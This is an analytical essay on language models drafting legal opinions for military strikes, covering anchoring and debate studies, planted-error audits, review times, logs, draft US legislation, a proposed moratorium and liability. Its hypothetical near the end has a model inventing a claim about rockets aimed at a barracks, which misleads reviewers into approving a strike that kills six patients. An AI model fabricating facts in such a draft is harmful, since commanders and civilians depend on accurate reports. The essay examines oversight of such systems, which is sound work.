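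A model could also draft the case for and against the strike, so that the adviser receives both of the invented opinions on the clinic instead of one. Two studies suggest that this might help. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000), German car experts heard a price for a used car and then estimated its value. The price influenced them less if they first had to think of reasons why it might be wrong. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes, Valentine and colleagues, 2024), pairs of language models argued for opposite answers to questions about stories that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the debate.

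The text contained the right answers to those questions, but the file in a close proportionality case does not contain a right answer. The debate result is therefore evidence that opposing drafts would help an adviser find out whether a drone is available, but weaker evidence that they would help decide whether six deaths are too many. Opposing drafts also double the reading and can make a clear case look close. A model could write a competent argument for bombing the camp where people knit socks, and a commander who wanted to bomb it could sign that argument as the justification.

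Armed forces could instead forbid the model to say whether the expected harm would be excessive. The model would set out the expected harm, the advantage, the alternatives and the gaps in the evidence, and leave the last sentence blank. The evidence that this would help is indirect. Experiments on anchoring and on writing assistants make it likely that a ready-made verdict influences the person who reads it, but no one has tested legal advisers with the verdict removed. The rest of the text would also still be slanted, since the invented opinion that opens with forty rockets leans towards approval even without its final sentence.

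Leaving the proportionality judgment blank in the model's draft deprives the adviser of a second opinion, which can point to a missed fact even when its verdict is wrong. The adviser could still ask the model for its opinion after recording their own, as long as the model's opinion stays out of the draft that goes to the commander. Enforcement would be imperfect, because an adviser could ask a general chatbot on the same network the same question.

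### Planted errors, minimum times and logs

A supervisor can put a known error into a draft and see whether the reviewer finds it. Airports test their staff this way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), reports that people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7 per cent of them when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. If the same is true of legal drafts, a model's remaining errors would become harder to catch as it became more accurate, and planting a few more would keep reviewers looking.

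Planted errors are also the only safeguard here that measures how many mistakes get through. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 80 per cent, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. Supervisors should plant omissions as well as false statements, because a reviewer who spots an invented launcher may still miss that a summary leaves out page 31. They can't plant a wrong verdict in a close case, because there is no agreed right verdict.

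A false harm estimate left in a live file could lead to deaths. Using files from finished operations avoids this risk, though reviewers may recognise them and try harder. With live files, the system would have to block the commander's approval until a second officer had removed the false estimate.

A minimum review time is simpler, and would mostly limit the number of strikes. At ten minutes each, a thousand strikes a day would take about 167 hours of review. Five reviewers on duty around the clock provide 120 hours, so the headquarters would have to add two more or stop at 720 strikes. Some evidence suggests that haste makes people easier to influence, as it did in the experiment with slanted writing assistants, but there is little evidence that a compulsory wait makes them think, since an adviser can spend it answering email. Troops under fire would need an exemption, and commanders would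 have reasons to use it more broadly than intended.

The case for a minimum review time rests partly on law. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) accepts that the circumstances determine which precautions are feasible, but argues that a party can't use time pressure it created as an excuse. This argument is persuasive for a planned campaign, in which the headquarters chooses how many targets to strike each day. It applies less well when the target is a launcher that leaves its shelter for five minutes.

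Logs make it possible to check the other safeguards. A useful log would keep the model version, the adviser's request, every draft including the discarded ones, the pages opened, the first recorded view and the later edits. Without the request, an auditor won't know whether the adviser asked for an opinion on the strike or an opinion supporting it.

Several bills in the US Congress would require some record-keeping. Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout* reports that Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require detailed records of how forces selected their targets and would protect whistleblowers. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the bills and criticizes them for giving little guidance on which information investigators would need to reconstruct an AI-influenced decision.

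Storing the records is a smaller problem than their effect on candour. An adviser who expects outsiders to read a first impression may write a bland one, and governments will want to keep legal advice confidential. Independent auditors inside the classified system could reduce both problems. Congress could also ask for totals without seeing any opinion. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) addresses what it should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting. But somebody has to read the records. In the Minab case, an analyst had noted in 2019 that the site had changed, but the note made no difference.

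### Procedures for a ninety-second decision

Most of these safeguards assume that the adviser has at least a few minutes. The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, published an article about a commander who has ninety seconds to decide on a strike. At 02:47 an allied country's model recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The legal officer, on the radio, has thirty seconds to advise. The commander improvises a procedure and approves the strike, which goes as planned, and then thinks about it for six months. The article criticizes published Australian doctrine for setting no standard for this moment, and proposes five procedures that units could try in the meantime.

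| Procedure | What it could add | How it could become a habit |
|---|---|---|
| The operator states the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the origin of the data, and the commander acknowledges each | The commander at least hears which model it is and where the data came from | The commander repeats the words, and the score becomes an anchor |
| Staff flag a recommendation if its data are of unknown origin or come from an ally, or if the model has recently changed | Staff must document flagged strikes more fully, which can lead to a review afterwards | In a coalition nearly every strike carries a flag, and none of the flags stops a strike |
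| A second authority must approve if the expected harm is above a threshold or an ally supplied the recommendation | Another person can object | The second person reads the same file and assumes that the first one checked it |
| The legal officer runs through five questions | The questions direct attention to evidence and authority | Both officers learn the expected answers |
| The unit records the model, the confidence, the checks and the flags after each strike | Higher headquarters can look for patterns | Staff fill in the form from the draft |

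One of the legal officer's questions is whether the target is lawful on verification that the unit holds independently of the AI. This is probably the best question on the list, because a model can't supply that verification. Another is whether the proportionality assessment holds against the collateral damage estimate. That estimate covers only the harm, so the officer should also ask what the strike would achieve. Going through five questions in thirty seconds leaves six seconds to ask and answer each one.

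The article also asks the Australian military to publish a grid that sets a standard for each combination of targeting phase, tempo and role the AI might play. Five phases, three tempos and three roles would make 45 cells, which the article leaves blank. It presents its five procedures as examples to provoke discussion, and ends by reminding commanders that they can say no. Nobody has published a test of the procedures. Their main attraction is that a unit could try them in its next exercise, without waiting for new doctrine, and plant errors to find out whether they help.

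### What present rules require

Official rules tend to describe the human role in a single phrase. According to The Cove's comparison, the American phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the British one is "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles, revised in 2024, call for appropriate judgment and care and for clear human responsibility.

The American phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last reissued in January 2023. The directive governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so it generally does not cover a language model that drafts legal opinions. Britain's Joint Service Publication 936 (version 1.1, November 2024) applies to AI across defence and would cover such a tool, but the word "appropriate" leaves open what the lawyer must do with the draft.

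Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers software that only advises, but there is a reasonable argument that it does when the software changes how a force chooses its targets. If it does, states also have to decide when to repeat the review. The Cove proposes a new review whenever developers update, retrain or replace the underlying model. Under that proposal, Maven would have needed at least one new review in 2026, when other models replaced Claude. However, the United States is not bound by Article 36 and reviews weapons under its own policy.

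American law on military AI may change. Several senators introduced bills on the subject in May and June 2026, and on 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee included much of their content in its draft of the annual defence policy bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the text mostly follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The draft would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) describes it as the committee's first attempt to regulate military AI.

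Section 1647 of the draft covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. Just Security reports that it would sort systems into two tiers by the human judgment they need, and would require training in how to question or override a system's output. These provisions could apply to a model that drafts strike opinions. But the draft partly defines ultimate responsibility as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". This suits a drone, but a drafting model uses no force, so an officer who could switch it off at any time might meet that part of the definition without reading the file.

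None of the senators' bills specifies how much time or information a reviewer needs. A critic of a separate bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin told Responsible Statecraft that requiring "appropriate" human judgment without defining it was a loophole. The wording is deliberately vague because one standard has to cover both a missile defence battery and a week-long review, but this leaves auditors without anything they can measure.

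The House version is shorter and in one respect more direct. Its section 1524 would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about using force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called the extension to mission planning a "big change." Section 1524 would leave the content of the new rules largely to the Pentagon.

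Neither version was law by mid-October. Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that a motion to bring the Senate bill to the floor failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. The House passed its own bill on 22 July by 216 to 212. On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the bill the House had passed with one from a Senate committee. The two chambers usually agree on a final text in December or January, and may drop any of these sections.

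The president, meanwhile, signed a memorandum on 5 June that orders the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, according to Liang. No new version appears to be public. The rewrite could weaken the directive or extend it to decision support. Hegseth's order in January that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models suggests that the department wants fewer restraints. For now, CNN has reported, American law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI.

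International talks have gone no further. UN General Assembly resolution 80/58 provided for informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, open to organisations as well as states. Such exchanges can shape later negotiations but don't bind anyone. In the separate UN talks on autonomous weapons, 42 states called in September 2025 for "meaningful human control". Australia was not among them. The phrase is more a proposal for new law than a description of existing law.

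### The case for a moratorium

In its briefing for the Geneva exchanges, Human Rights Watch asks states to stop basing targeting decisions on any AI system, including generative AI, until they have rules and guarantees in place. These include reliable and explainable systems, human control that doesn't demand more than users can mentally handle, and an assurance that life-and-death decisions are not automated in practice.

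The argument is that armed forces are fielding these systems faster than anyone can test them, that the speed of AI-assisted targeting leaves too little time for precautions, and that users defer to outputs whose faults they can't see. The evidence on Iran, medical advice and drafting gives all three claims some support. The point about testing is the strongest, because a commander can't take sensible precautions against a tool's mistakes without knowing what those mistakes are, and no one has published error rates for strike opinions.

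The moratorium's scope depends on the words "as the basis". It clearly covers a machine verdict that a commander adopts. It might also cover a search that finds the report on page 31, and stopping that could leave the patients in the clinic worse off. Human Rights Watch does not show that every use is worse than the method it replaces. The Minab database became inaccurate years before language models were part of Maven. A state that joined the moratorium would also be at a disadvantage if its enemy did not, though this argument is weaker for checks that protect civilians than for tools that produce more targets.

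Sari and Evans instead argue for separating legal duties from ethical ones. The separation is useful because breaching them has different consequences. If a staff does not take feasible steps to verify a target, the state has broken the law. If a commander takes every step the law requires but feels no weight in deciding that six people will die, many would call that a moral failure, but no court would convict anyone for it. Calling both failures a lack of "meaningful human control" makes the legal duty sound like an aspiration, and a government that rejects the aspiration could then think it is free of the duty.

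Human Rights Watch agrees with some of this. It criticizes declarations about "responsible" military AI as imprecise and says they may obscure obligations that states already have. The disagreement is about what to do in the meantime. On a strictly legal view, a force may use any tool that allows it to meet its duties, and nothing in Article 57 forbids a commander from reading a model's output. Supporters of a moratorium reply that a force that has never measured its tool's performance can't know whether it is meeting those duties.

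That reply seems right, but it supports a narrower restriction than a general halt. A force could keep using models for searches that people check against the file, and hold off on using them for drafts and verdicts until it had planted errors to measure how many mistakes its reviewers miss. The separation of law from ethics is also limited here, because the proportionality rule requires a judgment about whether harm is excessive, and nobody can make that judgment without putting some value on lives.

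### Who answers for a strike approved on a faulty draft

Suppose a model's draft includes an invented claim that the enemy will fire the rockets at a barracks of 400 soldiers tonight. The file contains an annex that describes the rockets as obsolete and a report that the enemy has no launcher for them. The adviser signs without opening either document. The commander approves the strike, and six patients die for almost no military gain.

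The state is the easiest party to hold legally responsible. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which binds the United States, makes a state responsible for the acts of its armed forces, as does Additional Protocol I for the states that joined it. Nobody has to prove that any individual was guilty. The strike probably breached the proportionality rule, because the annex was available and a reasonable person would have used it. The state can't avoid responsibility by blaming the company that supplied the model. It can owe compensation, but victims often have no court in which to claim it.

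Convicting the commander would be much harder. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime in a war between states to launch an attack knowing that it will cause "clearly excessive" civilian harm. The word "clearly" excludes close cases, and the harm must be excessive in relation to the *overall* military advantage. The United States has not joined the treaty. Even before a court with jurisdiction, this commander would have a good defence, because the commander believed the strike would save 400 soldiers, and a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it means the accused lacked the required knowledge.

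A footnote to the court's Elements of Crimes, which define each offence in detail, makes prosecution harder still. It requires the accused to have made the value judgment that the harm would be clearly excessive. A commander who knew about the obsolete rockets but never compared them with the patients could argue that they had made no such judgment. The Galić judges instead required the accused to have known of the *circumstances* that gave rise to an expectation of excessive casualties. Under that test, a commander who had read the annex and signed anyway would be at greater risk of conviction.

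The criminal law therefore does little to encourage commanders to read the annex, because doing so gives them knowledge that a prosecutor would need to prove and that they would not get from the draft alone. Carelessness alone is not enough for this crime, though judges can infer knowledge from the evidence and would be sceptical of an officer who had ordered the staff to keep bad news out of the summaries.

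Command responsibility does not fill the accountability gap well. It makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A model is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime. If the officer who approved the strike lacked the knowledge required for a crime, there may have been no crime for the officer's general to prevent. The doctrine would fit better if officers were knowingly signing false drafts and the general had seen reports of it.

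The adviser is even less likely to be criminally liable. Advisers don't launch attacks, and the Rome Statute generally requires someone who assists a crime to have acted for the purpose of facilitating it. A lawyer who knowingly signs a false opinion so that an unlawful strike can go ahead might meet that requirement. One who failed to check a draft would not, but could face professional discipline for incompetence.

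Military discipline is more likely to reach both of them, because American military law can punish a negligent failure to perform a duty. After an American aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people, the US military took administrative action against 16 of its members. It brought no criminal charges, saying they had not known they were attacking a hospital. A faulty draft would probably lead to a similar outcome. Just Security points out that existing forms of responsibility still apply when forces use AI, but that mixed causes make it harder to decide who was at fault.

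### When relying on the draft could be reasonable

The commander's best argument is that reasonable commanders rely on their staff and can rely on a good model in the same way. This argument could succeed on a question of fact. It would be stronger if the headquarters had tested the model on old files resembling the clinic file, the adviser had followed the checking procedure, and nothing in the draft looked wrong.

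Slotkin's bill contains a possible yardstick. Before the defence secretary could waive its restriction on autonomous weapons, the department would have to show that a system's error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators. If the same standard were applied to drafting, a low overall error rate could hide a high one on certain files. In a hypothetical test on a thousand old files, a model makes 20 serious errors and human captains make 30, so relying on the model looks reasonable. But 25 of the files concern buildings whose use has changed, and on those the model makes 12 errors and the captains make four. A commander who relied on the model for a clinic with fourteen-month-old images would be using it on the kind of file where it does worst.

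The argument also weakens when the commander has had a warning. An officer who knows that the model guesses when a file lacks information, or that reviewers are approving a hundred drafts in a morning, has a reason to ask for the page that mentions the barracks. That check takes a minute, so it is hard to call it unfeasible before a planned strike. If the headquarters created the rush itself, a court that accepted Human Rights Watch's view would give the lack of time little weight.

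None of this helps decide whether six deaths were too many, because close cases have no agreed answers to test a model against. If a commander let the draft settle that question, the strike might still be lawful, but the commander would have to defend it using what was in the file and could not cite the model's record as a reason for accepting its answer.
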